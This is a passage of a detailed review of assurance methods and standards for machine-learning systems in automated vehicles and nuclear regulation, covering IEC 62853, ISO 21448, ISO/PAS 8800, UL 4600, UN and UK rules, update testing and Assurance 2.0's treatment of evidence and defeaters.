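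| Orange | The specifications met it partly, and more work was needed |
| Yellow | The specifications alone did not meet it, but developing the vehicle or service under other safety standards might |
| Red | The specifications did not meet it, and it needed further development or had to wait until the service was running |

White marked the original outcomes and requirements, and purple marked goals that continued in another diagram.

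The colours are useful because they keep unfinished work visible. When a goal was unmet, the team put the explanation in a box meant for evidence, and the colours reduce the risk that a hurried reader will mistake it for support. In CAE, such an explanation would fit better as a reason for doubt.

Some of the open goals were basic. The team had only brainstormed about hazards, so it had not fully identified the key functions that the service needed to protect. It would need a deeper analysis of both the service and the vehicle to find the faults that threatened those functions and decide how to treat them. Other goals, such as keeping the public's trust and responding flexibly to failures, could only be addressed once the service was operating. Goals about informing stakeholders depended partly on areas of the standard that the team had not applied.

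Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the method was effective, but the evidence is weak because the service was invented and no operator or customer tested the additions. The team also began with a rough specification, which almost any careful review would have improved, and drawing the FRAM model had exposed gaps before the comparison with IEC's outcomes began.

The requirements are also vague. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a service provider should specify uptime, downtime and the damage to avoid, for example, but most of their published requirements repeat IEC's wording with the name of the service inserted. None of them limits how long a stopped vehicle may wait for recovery. Because a parcel service has no passengers, the study did not deal with the people stranded on the hard shoulder. It did produce requirements about compensation and keeping users informed, which an analysis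 of the vehicle alone would probably have missed.

### Open systems dependability

In *開放系総合信頼性の標準化* ("Standardising open systems dependability"), Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues (2019) recount how IEC 62853 grew out of DEOS, a Japanese research project on dependable software. Kinoshita and Takeyama, of Kanagawa University, also wrote the third TIGARS note.

The IEC defines an open system as one whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time and look different from different points of view. A parcel service fits this definition well. The operator adds vehicles, a supplier replaces a neural network and the council changes the road layout. A customer may think of the service as an app, while a mechanic thinks of it as a fleet of vans, and nobody understands the whole service.

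Some failures will therefore have causes that nobody anticipated. IEC accepts that engineers cannot prevent these failures, but they can work out which functions matter most and prepare to restore them. An operator that can recover a van from anywhere on its route is better prepared for a flood, a cyberattack or a software fault, even if it predicted none of them.

The standard organises this work into four "process views". Each brings together activities from the whole life of a system that address one concern.

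| Process view | Purpose | Example for the parcel service |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus building | Agree on what the system is and should do, and keep the agreement up to date | The operator and the council agree where vans may stop |
| Accountability achievement | Settle who answers for a broken agreement and what remedy they owe | The operator pays for damage and explains what happened |
| Failure response | Keep the service going as far as possible and limit the harm | Staff move a stopped van and send another |
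| Change accommodation | Adapt the system to new circumstances and to what people learn from failures | Engineers change how a van chooses a stopping place |

The four depend on each other. Suppose a van breaks down across a dropped kerb and blocks a wheelchair user. Staff move the van, and the operator apologises and pays any compensation due. Investigators find that the agreement on stopping places never mentioned dropped kerbs. Engineers change the software, and the operator and the council revise their agreement, which may require new plans for breakdowns.

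The dependability standard covers accountability because, as Kinoshita and colleagues explain, meeting a specification is not enough to justify trust when nobody can assume the specification is complete, as with deep learning. IEC expects clear obligations to encourage people to keep their agreements and to ensure that remedies are available if they don't. This is reasonable, but compensation does not prevent a collision, so accountability cannot replace evidence that the vehicle detects people.

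### Why the claim is about the life cycle

In the third TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the claim that a deployed system "will continue to perform as required in future". They say the claim is about the system's life cycle, not the system itself.

Tests of a van apply to the van as it is today. In two years it may have a different neural network, from a supplier that doesn't know how the change will affect the rest of the vehicle. Its surroundings and the public's expectations may have changed too. An assessor can't test that future van now, but can examine how the delivery company detects problems, decides on changes, checks them and responds when something goes wrong.

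Waymo uses similar reasoning in its safety case when it supports a release by examining the process used to approve it. This has the same weakness as relying on compliance, because a company can follow a good process and still release a bad update. A claim about the life cycle can help justify the first deployment, but each later version needs its own evidence.

Kinoshita and Takeyama wanted to make the rules of such a life cycle precise enough for stakeholders to examine and agree on. Their model is a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A token might hold a new version of the van's software and its test results. The token can move from "tested" to "approved for release" only if it carries evidence that the agreed conditions, including any approvals, are met. Several tokens can move at once, so the model can represent staff restoring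 the service while engineers develop a permanent repair.

They had published the mathematics of this model in 2019, but two companion tools were still being planned. One would specify what evidence each document in the life cycle should contain. The other would be a common platform where companies could compare and share assurance about their systems. Even with all three, people would have to supply the expert judgements, and a mistaken judgement could pass through a correctly designed workflow.

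### Arguing that a change is safe

The project's outline safety case included three claims about future trust but did little to develop them. Section 10 of the 2021 templates, by Bloomfield and colleagues, expands them. The changes that stakeholders agree on must be adequate, engineers must implement and deploy them correctly, and the mechanisms for making changes must also be adequate.

Suppose the parcel company wants to retrain its detection network because the vans keep braking for bin bags. To support the first claim, it has to define the improvement and assess its effect on the whole system. A network that has learned to ignore bags might also ignore a crouching child, so the company may need to add an extra safety monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask developers to consider the risk of not updating the system, which may be greater if the update corrects a serious flaw.

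For the second claim, the templates separate components that use machine learning from those that don't. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that established procedures are adequate for changes to conventional components. For a retrained network, they expect tests to show that it performs as well as the old one. An overall score is not enough, because it can hide regression faults.

They also suggest a phased roll-out, which is sensible but reveals only fairly common problems. If the company runs the new network in 20 vans for 10 hours a day over two weeks, it collects 2,800 hours of driving. If there are no failures, and assuming a constant failure rate, the company can be 95% confident that the vans fail less than about once in 930 hours. A fault that injures somebody once in 100,000 hours would probably not appear in the trial.

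During a phased roll-out, old and new versions also share the road, and the company has to show that they interact safely. For example, two vans might meet at a narrow gap where the new version always waits and the old version waits for the other van to move. Both vans follow their specifications but block the road. IEC 62853 calls this an interaction error.

The third claim covers changes on different timescales. A component failure or an attack needs an immediate response, a security update can take longer, and a new law may take years. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend regular reviews, for example to check whether hazards occur as often as the safety case assumed. The process for making changes also needs updating. If attackers learn to forge software updates, the company must replace its delivery method, and the replacement needs assurance too. This could go on indefinitely, so the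 templates go no further than the frameworks for changing the system and its supporting infrastructure.

Bloomfield and colleagues' list of defeaters includes changes too complex to specify, changes too frequent for the framework to capture, and updates that nobody can certify. In response, they mostly suggest more testing, limited deployment and safety monitors. In one worked diagram, they leave a doubt about re-verification in place because the evidence may not be strong enough to remove it. The templates therefore give developers a good list of what to justify after retraining, but no new way to show that the retrained network is safe.

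### Later use of the standard

Vehicle developers show little sign of having taken up IEC 62853. IEC (2018) planned to leave the text unchanged until 2024, and its list of the responsible committee's standards still shows the 2018 edition with no revision under way.

Work on similar ideas has continued in Japan. *Toward Dependability Assurance Framework for Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a project, run jointly with a self-driving start-up, that uses assurance cases to try to build consensus among stakeholders, including the public. Yutaka Matsubara of Nagoya University, who wrote the parcel study with Bloomfield, later analysed driverless services operating in four countries and regions (Matsubara (2024), in *Dependability of Automated Driving*). The abstracts of both papers discuss dependability but don't mention the standard.

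Other developers have used a newer document, ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for automated driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument about deployed vehicles on this specification. It divides the work into monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes, and updating and maintaining vehicles. These activities overlap with much of IEC's failure response and change accommodation. The paper gives less attention to consensus and accountability, and includes communication with stakeholders as one activity within change management.

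Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, apply their framework to Wayve's driving system, in which a single neural network performs all the driving tasks. The templates separate learned components from conventional ones, but this helps little here because changing how the vehicle drives will usually mean changing that network. Under the framework, each update requires an impact assessment, regression tests and a revised safety case. The paper describes these methods but does not apply them to an actual update.

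### Testing software updates in 2026

Manufacturers now send many updates to vehicles wirelessly. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) distinguishes updates to core systems, which can affect critical functions, from updates to applications such as navigation. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) cite two faulty updates that reached vehicles. One caused Jeeps to lose drive power, and the other often disabled Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system.

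One difficulty is the number of versions. If owners can accept or refuse each of ten independent updates, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations, before allowing for different models of car. A company that runs its own fleet can avoid most of this variation by deciding what every vehicle installs, although it will still have mixed versions during a phased roll-out.

Bombarda and colleagues, who include engineers from General Motors, studied simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping on seven types of vehicle. Their 224 tests took about 59 hours to run, which they consider impractical for every update. They therefore recorded how close the system came to failing in each test before the update. The cruise control had to stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, so a test with a smallest gap of 21 metres had a margin of 1 metre. After an update, engineers run the tests with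 the smallest margins first.

In trials with five updates, this order found failures sooner than a random order or an existing method did. The group also tried leaving some tests out. For some updates, this saved up to about 4 hours and still found 95.6% of the tests that would have failed. Across all five, it saved up to about 3.3 hours on average but found only 78.8%. Missing about a fifth of the failing tests to save a few hours would be hard to defend in a safety case. Changing the order doesn't miss any failing tests if engineers eventually run every test.

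The method works best for small updates, after which mostly the same tests remain the most demanding. Bombarda and colleagues used conventional control software, for which this is often a reasonable assumption. A retrained neural network may fail in a situation it previously handled with a wide margin, so the old margins would be a less reliable guide to which tests to run.

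## Standards and regulators in 2019 and now

A developer that has to justify a new or updated vehicle would normally look for a standard to follow. The eighth of Bloomfield and colleagues' TIGARS notes, written by three researchers at Kanagawa University, listed the standards that existed at the end of 2019. The researchers called it a snapshot because many committees had only recently started work.

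### The survey of late 2019

The survey sorts the documents into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Status at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance and system life cycles | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 on life cycles, IEC 62853 on open systems | Published, with some revisions planned or under way |
| AI in general | Eight ISO/IEC documents on subjects such as risk management, trustworthiness, ethics and testing | All still in preparation |
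| Autonomous systems | ISO/PAS 21448 on performance limits, ISO 22737 on low-speed automated driving, UL 4600 on safety cases, IEEE P7009 on fail-safe design | Only ISO/PAS 21448 published |

The standards in the first group were mature because they deal with engineering in general, whereas AI standards were newer. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had set up a joint committee on AI in October 2017, and it had published little apart from some standards on big data. Of the eight AI documents, two were new projects, five were at the later stage of work items that a committee had agreed to write, and only the one on trustworthiness had become a draft report. Five of the eight were planned as technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, so even the finished set would have given developers few requirements to meet.

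Other organisations had moved faster by keeping their guidance general. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles for AI, including transparency, accountability and robustness. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these are not at an engineering level. For example, an engineer cannot test a pedestrian detector against "human-centred values". Companies had written more practical guidance, but it was voluntary. Eleven of them produced *Safety First for Automated Driving*, and Uber drew up internal guidelines after a review of its own approach prompted by an accident.

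The survey gives most documents only a sentence or two. It is good evidence that standards for machine learning were late, but it offers little evidence of whether the published ones were any good. It is also slightly out of date, because it cites the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, while the TIGARS note on security cites the 2018 edition.

### What the two vehicle standards left out

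ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, to road vehicles. Stroud (2025), in *Automotive Systems Engineering Standards and Regulations*, describes the ISO 26262 life cycle as based on the V-model, in which engineers write requirements down one side of a V and test against them up the other. The standard also grades functions by risk, from A to D, and higher grades require more rigorous work.

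In the second TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 mainly deals with malfunctions caused by failures in the system. A broken cable on the golf cart that cuts off the camera image would be a malfunction. But when YOLO labelled a printed car "bed" in the laboratory, nothing had broken. The computer did the arithmetic correctly, and the network gave the answer its training had led to.

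ISO/PAS 21448 covers this second kind of problem, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its scope includes the performance limits of sensors and AI components, and misuse by drivers, such as trusting a system too much. As a PAS, it was a preliminary document that the committee could issue before agreeing on a full standard.

The 2019 version applied only up to level 2 on the usual scale of driving automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road throughout. It therefore did not cover driverless taxis. Discussions had only begun about level 3 and above, and about monitoring and updating sensors and AI components after sale, which matters a great deal for a network that will be retrained.

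Both standards also left developers to specify what a learned component should do. The V-model depends on requirements, and nobody could write one for recognising a pedestrian. Bloomfield and colleagues mention two research proposals, one of which is Salay and Czarnecki's suggestion of partial specifications, such as limits on a pedestrian's height or distance from the vehicle. The software could then reject a "pedestrian" five metres tall. This would catch some false detections, but it wouldn't help when the network misses a person altogether, because there would be no height to check.

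Koopman and Wagner suggested treating the training data as the requirements for the learned part, with ordinary requirements for everything else and a monitor to restrict the network's output. This gives an assessor something to inspect, but ten thousand labelled photographs specify the right answer only for those photographs. If none of them shows a person in a wheelchair, the assessor has to notice the omission without a written requirement to check the data against.

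### Recommendations to standards bodies

One of the three recommendations Bloomfield and colleagues made was that standards bodies keep duplication to a minimum, because separate committees working on one topic can produce inconsistent results. Their main example was risk management. ISO already had a general standard, ISO 31000, and another for systems and software, ISO/IEC 16085. The new AI committee was planning a third, ISO/IEC 23894.

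Their other example was trustworthiness, for which the AI committee had a working group, although IEC had a whole committee on dependability. The two ideas overlap, so a developer could easily end up presenting the same braking record under both headings. IEC defines dependability as the "ability to perform as and when required", and includes availability and, in some cases, safety and security. The AI committee's report on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, came out in 2020 and defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified. Its list also includes availability, safety and security, but adds privacy and accountability.

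Even "assurance" had two meanings. The programme that partly funded TIGARS defined it as justified confidence, which an assessor holds, while ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defined it as the grounds for confidence, which a developer supplies.

Some overlap is reasonable, since a general risk standard will not cover poisoned training data. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that builds on ISO 31000, which makes contradictions less likely but still adds another document. The project was not entirely consistent on this point either, since its third note included a request for several new standards to support IEC 62853, including versions for particular industries.

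The group also recommended an authoritative introductory guide for companies new to the field, including a survey of the basic safety standards. Many of these companies were IT firms without a traditional manufacturer's experience, and Bloomfield and colleagues feared that they would concentrate on their strengths and miss essential safety knowledge. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, had already published free guidance on autonomous systems, but it concentrates on problems peculiar to autonomy, and newcomers needed the foundations as well. They still do, and Stroud opened his 2025 talk with an old joke about how many standards there are to choose from.

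Their last recommendation was that committees should first tackle the problems existing standards could not solve, such as how to test learned components, handle training data, deal with systems that adapt, and address the human side of working with AI. Documents that merely restated a general standard for AI could wait.

ISO 22737, the standard for low-speed automated driving, suggests that this advice was needed. Adelard reviewed it in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, and called the standard an "egregious example" of avoiding the issue. It excluded sensors based on machine learning and required only about five tests. The golf cart was the sort of slow vehicle that such a standard might be expected to help with, but its pedestrian detector would have been outside the scope.

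The general AI standards were arriving slowly. Besides the report on trustworthiness, the same study lists nine documents from the AI committee, only five of which had reached the committee draft stage.

### What the project asked of regulators

Adelard summarises its advice to regulators as a principles-based framework, with an interpretation of existing standards for the near term. The TIGARS overview recommends an approach that is "outcome-based" and takes account of risk. For example, a prescriptive rule might require a vehicle to have two forward cameras, while an outcome-based rule might require it to stop for people in its path at least as reliably as a careful driver, and leave the developer to show that it does. An inspector can quickly check that a vehicle has the cameras, but this doesn't ensure that it can see people, because low sun may blind two identical cameras at the same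 time.

NCC Group, Adelard's parent company, makes a similar case in *Goal-based regulation*, arguing that prescriptive rules are clear but can stifle innovation and encourage box-ticking. The company sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It also concedes that people disagree about what goal-based regulation means, and that some treat it as a loosening of the rules. Goal-based regulation can loosen the rules if a regulator sets a goal without saying how to measure it, because the developer then decides what counts as meeting it.

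In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues also called for companies to share much more about algorithms, training data, benchmarks, incidents and the growth of reliability over time, in enough detail for independent researchers to analyse. The third TIGARS note adds assurance itself to the list of things to share. Vehicles from different makers will meet on the road with nobody in overall control, so each maker has some reason to care how well the others have justified the safety of their vehicles.

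Kinoshita and Takeyama planned their common platform partly for this purpose. Each system would have a short code, such as (D4, S4, P3, I4), showing its level on several scales. Trade groups would agree on what each level required in their industry, and an authority would certify the result. The evidence would stay online, with different access for different users, so that an authority could check whether a system still met its level after a change. Bloomfield and colleagues say that regulators could give companies incentives to join, but they do not say what the incentives should be. A company with a bad record would need a strong incentive.

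According to the note, openness also has to be balanced against security, intellectual property and privacy. For example, a full account of how a sticker made a cart fail to detect a pedestrian would help other developers, but it would also help anyone who wanted to cause the same failure.

Finally, they asked for clear accountability, including remedies for people harmed. They regarded this as a major basis for public acceptance because assurance about a system's future can't be perfect. The notes leave open how to divide responsibility, for instance when a supplier's update causes a crash in another company's vehicle.

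### What a regulator needs in order to judge an argument

Regulation by outcome is harder for the regulator. Suppose a safety case claims that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians. An assessor with a checklist can confirm that a signed test report exists and names the right software version. An assessor judging the argument has to ask where the pictures came from, whether any were also used in training, and what the missed 5% have in common. If the missed pedestrians are mostly children, the average is misleading. The assessor also needs to know what the vehicle does after a miss, and must be able to demand more evidence or refuse permission.

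Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already judged safety cases against a set of safety assessment principles, supported by more detailed guides. This approach makes Adelard's study for ONR useful well beyond nuclear power. Adelard examined whether the principles and guides would still work for machine learning, and delivered the final version of its study in June 2021. It concluded that the principles were sound but that the guidance needed interpretation and additions.

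One difficulty was that the principles require a nuclear operator to understand its safety systems. Nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning step by step as they could with ordinary code. Adelard therefore proposed three levels of understanding:

1. The operator knows how reliable the product is in its intended use, how that was measured, what method it uses, and whether it goes on learning in service.
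2. The operator also knows what the training data covered, and broadly why the product makes its decisions. An operator at this level would know that a rover had never been trained in snow.
3. The operator can walk through individual decisions in detail and get reasons that a person can follow.

Adelard thought the first two levels were feasible in 2021 and the third was beyond most commercial products. It argued that the industry already accepts something similar, because people rely on complex mathematical models of how metal cracks without understanding every detail. The comparison is limited, because a specialist can check a fracture model against physics, but there may be no one who can do the same kind of check on a large neural network.

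British nuclear operators also have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. For conventional software they often show this by following an accepted standard, but this was hardly possible for machine learning. Adelard expected a safety case to justify using machine learning by explaining why a simpler design could not do the same job.

The study also found the regulator's own guidance ambiguous. ONR justifies safety software on two "legs". Production excellence is about how well the developer made the system, and independent confidence-building is a separate check that it is fit for use. The guidance allows at least three readings of how these relate. In the first, each leg must show on its own that the software is fit for use. In the second, the independent leg concentrates on weak spots in production excellence. In the third, production excellence covers only the process and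 its documents, and the independent leg must show that the product works.

The choice of reading matters for a neural network because there are few accepted standards for training one, which makes production excellence difficult to define. Almost the whole case therefore rests on the independent checks under the last reading, while both legs may be too weak under the first. Adelard suggested that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more specific claims, arguments and evidence. An inspector cannot judge how serious a gap is without knowing which claim the missing evidence was meant to support.

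Adelard combined a system's importance to safety with its independence from human control to decide how much scrutiny the system needs. It offered the levels below only as an illustration. They run from 1, the easiest to assure, to 4.

| Importance to safety | Gives advice | Acts under supervision | Fully automates part of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1: video with details of staff added | 2 | 3: exploratory rover |
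| Medium | 2: alert about unusual behaviour in process vessels | 3: choosing which video feed an operator sees | 4: crane that detects objects |
| High | 3: alarm for possible faults in the reactor core | 4: control system that needs approval for key decisions | 4: protection system that acts alone |

A regulator could start in the top left corner of the grid and gain experience before facing the hardest cases. But the grid may underrate advisory systems. If operators come to follow a system's suggestions without thinking, the system effectively controls the plant.

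Adelard recommended that ONR take part in research, trials and benchmarking, and make a training plan so that it would not run out of experts. It also advised ONR to watch how other industries used the new standards. The route map had three overlapping phases, the last running from three to ten years ahead.

ONR has followed much of this advice, though fairly slowly. ONR (2026) describes a trial, after a pilot in 2023, in which regulators and companies worked through two possible uses of AI. Both used machine learning to interpret images or video, and could be applied to monitoring and inspection. The companies included Sellafield, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the builder of Hinkley Point C.

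Adelard also wrote a follow-up, ONR's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), and updated the route map. By its own description, the new route map still outlines the foundation for a high-level framework. According to ONR's summary, its success will depend heavily on research elsewhere, because AI technologies are not yet mature. So five years after the first study, ONR was still preparing to judge safety cases for AI, despite its long experience with safety cases.

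### Vehicle standards in 2026

Standards for road vehicles are much better now than they were in 2019. ISO published the full version of ISO 21448 in June 2022. It applies to all levels of driving automation and covers activities after the vehicle enters service, which fills two gaps that Bloomfield and colleagues had noticed.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, comes closest to meeting Adelard's request that committees tackle the hard problems first. It deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including training data, testing and the argument that an AI component is safe enough, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is still a preliminary specification, as the first version of ISO 21448 was. It does not set a minimum performance for detecting pedestrians, so the developer has to propose one and defend it.

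UL 4600 was out to ballot when the TIGARS team did its survey. The American standards organisation UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. The standard requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, along with common pitfalls. One pitfall is that further learning can change a system's behaviour and so invalidate the case.

In the study for ONR, Adelard liked UL 4600's focus on outcomes and thought reviewers could use the pitfalls it lists to find doubts to raise against a safety case. But it found that much of the content repeated existing safety standards, and noted that performance criteria were out of scope. A developer can therefore cover every topic in UL 4600 and still have to persuade somebody that its detector is good enough. This is perhaps unavoidable in a standard that covers everything from delivery robots to lorries.

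The table sets out where the main documents stand and who has to be persuaded.

| Document | Status | Safety case | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Required | The developer arranges it, with more independent assessors for higher risks |
| ISO 21448 | Full standard since 2022 | Requires a justified decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer |
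| ISO/PAS 8800 | Preliminary specification since 2024 | Requires an assurance argument for the AI system | The developer |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Required | The developer and an independent assessor |
| UN rules on automated driving | Global technical regulation adopted in June 2026 | Required | The approval authority, in countries that approve vehicles before sale |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In law, with secondary rules still to come | Left to the secondary rules | The Vehicle Certification Agency |

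The first four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A developer that follows them may produce an excellent case that no public official reads.

### The UN rules and the Automated Vehicles Act

UNECE, the UN body responsible for the vehicle cybersecurity rules, adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, calls it the first internationally harmonised framework for such systems. Gardner also describes it as technology-neutral and based on performance, which is close to what Adelard wanted.

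Countries that voted for it must begin considering it for their national law, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. In some of these countries, such as the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A parallel UN Regulation is meant for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation after the UN notifies them, so one adopted in June could hardly apply before the end of 2026.

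The UN's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) has drafted guidance for both in its *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The document puts explanations and examples beside the text of the rules, and covers manufacturers' safety management systems, operating conditions, behaviour in critical situations and after failures, and the credibility of simulators. This should help authorities reach similar decisions about similar vehicles. But a technology-neutral rule does not specify how much training data is enough, so the authority will need people who can judge that.

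Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent in May 2024. To count as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act also requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the detail comes later, in secondary rules. While the bill was before Parliament, the government used 20 notes to explain the main powers to make such rules and guidance. In June 2025 it said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

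The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* sets out the planned system. The Vehicle Certification Agency would handle both technical approval and the separate authorisation of a vehicle as self-driving. A named company would be responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator would also have to oversee the journey. After authorisation, an in-use regulator would check that vehicles still meet the self-driving test.

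This meets the project's request for accountability well, since there is always a company to hold responsible. Handling both stages is demanding for the agency. It lets the agency build expertise in one place, but if the agency accepts a weak argument at approval, nobody else is likely to catch the mistake before the vehicle is on the road.

The safety principles were still being developed when the Department for Transport published its consultation on them. According to the department's *Automated Vehicles*, the in-use regulator might take them into account when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. The principles would not cover a car handing control back to a person, which other parts of the framework are to deal with. The department reports that some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the principles to extend to suppliers and software updates.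 The third TIGARS note had warned that suppliers may update learned components with effects the developer does not know about.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. These investigations should produce some of the shared incident data that Bloomfield and colleagues asked for in 2019. Their request for shared training data and benchmarks has had much less effect. Even mileage is often missing, so the American insurers' study could give a crash rate only for Waymo.

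## Assurance 2.0 and the 2021 argument templates

To judge a safety argument, an assessor needs to see what supports each claim and what might be wrong with that support. In the first TIGARS note, Adelard observed that methods for writing assurance cases had changed little since the 1990s and often concentrated on how to lay out an argument. The CAE blocks already dealt with layout. Adelard concluded that the new challenges lay in "reasoning and evidence rather than structure", such as extrapolating from trials or simulations to real use and showing that nobody has compromised the training data.

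The golf cart's developer, for example, could draw a diagram with the claim "the simulator represents the road" in the right place, but that would not help anyone find out whether the claim is true. Two assurance cases can also have identical diagrams even if one team tested its detector on photographs of the actual site and the other used pictures from the internet.

Adelard's response was Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2020 and presented at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in February 2021.

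### Deductive and inductive steps

An argument step is deductive if the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it more likely. An example of an inductive step is "The cart stopped for all 200 dummies in the trial, so it will stop for the next pedestrian." Bloomfield and Rushby say that steps in existing assurance cases are often inductive. They want authors to make every step deductive if they can, and to point out the gap if they can't.

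The usual way to do this is to write the missing assumption down as a side claim, such as that the next pedestrian will resemble the dummies in every respect that affects whether the cart stops. The conclusion then follows. The side claim adds no evidence about the cart, but it gives a reviewer a specific statement to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby write that deductive steps ensure that doubts "have nowhere to hide". Here, a reviewer can ask whether any of the dummies were child-sized, sitting down or carrying an umbrella.

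Early in a project, the team may not know what the missing assumption is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence. The team can carry on working, and the unsupported claim marks the step as unfinished.

They also recommend developing general theories outside the assurance case. A theory of sound testing, for example, would list the things that can make a test misleading. Specialists could review it once and many projects could use it, whereas now each team tends to invent its own list while writing its case.

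Even with strict reasoning, the result is weaker than a mathematical proof because its premises are only plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and call the approach "natural language deductivism". For machine learning, the side claim about resemblance is as hard to support as the original inductive step, so rewriting the step shows where evidence is missing but does not supply it.

### Relevance, provenance and weight

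Evidence can look strong but have little to do with the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct. The evidence for the oracle is extensive validation on the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the answer is "yes, a little". The old validation did not cover the changed requirements. Unless the team can find out more about what changed, Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight.

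In the 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues also address provenance. They split the use of a report into the claim that it purports to show something and the claim that it is trustworthy. Competent staff, a good process, control of software versions and adequate security can support the second claim. But that support also has to be trustworthy, and they warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". They suggest making the argument for trust once, in a separate part of the case, if the same people and tools produced many of the reports.

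Relevant and trustworthy evidence may still be weak, because an unsafe system could have produced it too. To measure this, Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula that Kemeny and Oppenheim published in 1952:

[P(E|H) − P(E|¬H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|¬H)]

H is the claim, ¬H is its opposite and E is the evidence. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim.

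Suppose 95% of adequate sensors pass an easy test in bright daylight, but so do 40% of inadequate ones. The measure for a pass is (0.95 − 0.40) / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.41. A harder test, with dusk scenes and partly hidden people, might pass 95% of adequate sensors but only 5% of inadequate ones. The measure would then be 0.90. An engineer who considered only how often adequate sensors pass would see no difference between the two tests.

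The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, given a pass, that the sensor is adequate. This probability differs from the measure because it also depends on how confident the engineer was beforehand.

| Test passed | Measure | Confidence if 10% before | If 50% before | If 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy daylight test | 0.41 | 21% | 70% | 96% |
| Harder dusk test | 0.90 | 68% | 95% | 99% |

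Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether the evidence can distinguish the claim from its opposite, and only then use the claim's probability as a measure of confidence. Without the first step, a rule that accepted any claim with a probability above 95% would let an engineer who started at 90% accept the sensor after the easy test, although nearly all the confidence preceded the test.

It is difficult to find out how often inadequate sensors pass. Engineers could make some bad sensors on purpose, for instance by leaving dusk scenes out of the training data, but a sensor with an unknown flaw may behave quite differently. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judgements such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. Used this way, the measure is mainly a reminder to ask whether an unsafe system could have produced the same result.

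### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater can undercut a claim or rebut it. "The test used only daylight pictures" undercuts the claim that the cart detects pedestrians. It weakens the evidence, though the claim may still be true. "The cart drove towards a man in a dark coat without detecting him" rebuts the claim.

Good engineers have always looked for such problems, but they often correct the case without recording the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to record each significant defeater and how they treated it, much as safety engineers already log hazards. The team can show that the doubt was mistaken, or change the system or the argument. If some doubt remains, somebody has to examine it and consciously accept it.

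Assurance 2.0 calls a case "indefeasible" when the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard is very demanding because nobody can check directly for doubts that no one has thought of. A reviewer can only judge how thoroughly people have searched for them, and that search may never be finished for a neural network on a public road.

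Another way to find doubts is to write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. A different team might write one for the golf cart, and it would need only one strong argument, however many successful stops the original team had recorded. It could cite the laboratory finding that the LiDAR sometimes missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to security, where an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

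They note that a completely independent team might structure its argument so differently that its objections would be irrelevant to the original case. They suggest starting by turning the claims in the original case into possible doubts. They had not yet evaluated counter-cases in practice and left this until people were using Assurance 2.0.

### The templates for Dstl

Bloomfield and colleagues had two examples in mind when they applied these ideas in the 2021 templates: a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. Neither has weapons, and the only defences are passive, such as armour. They call these uses "rather modest" and say this reflects how hard it is to justify the safety of machine learning.

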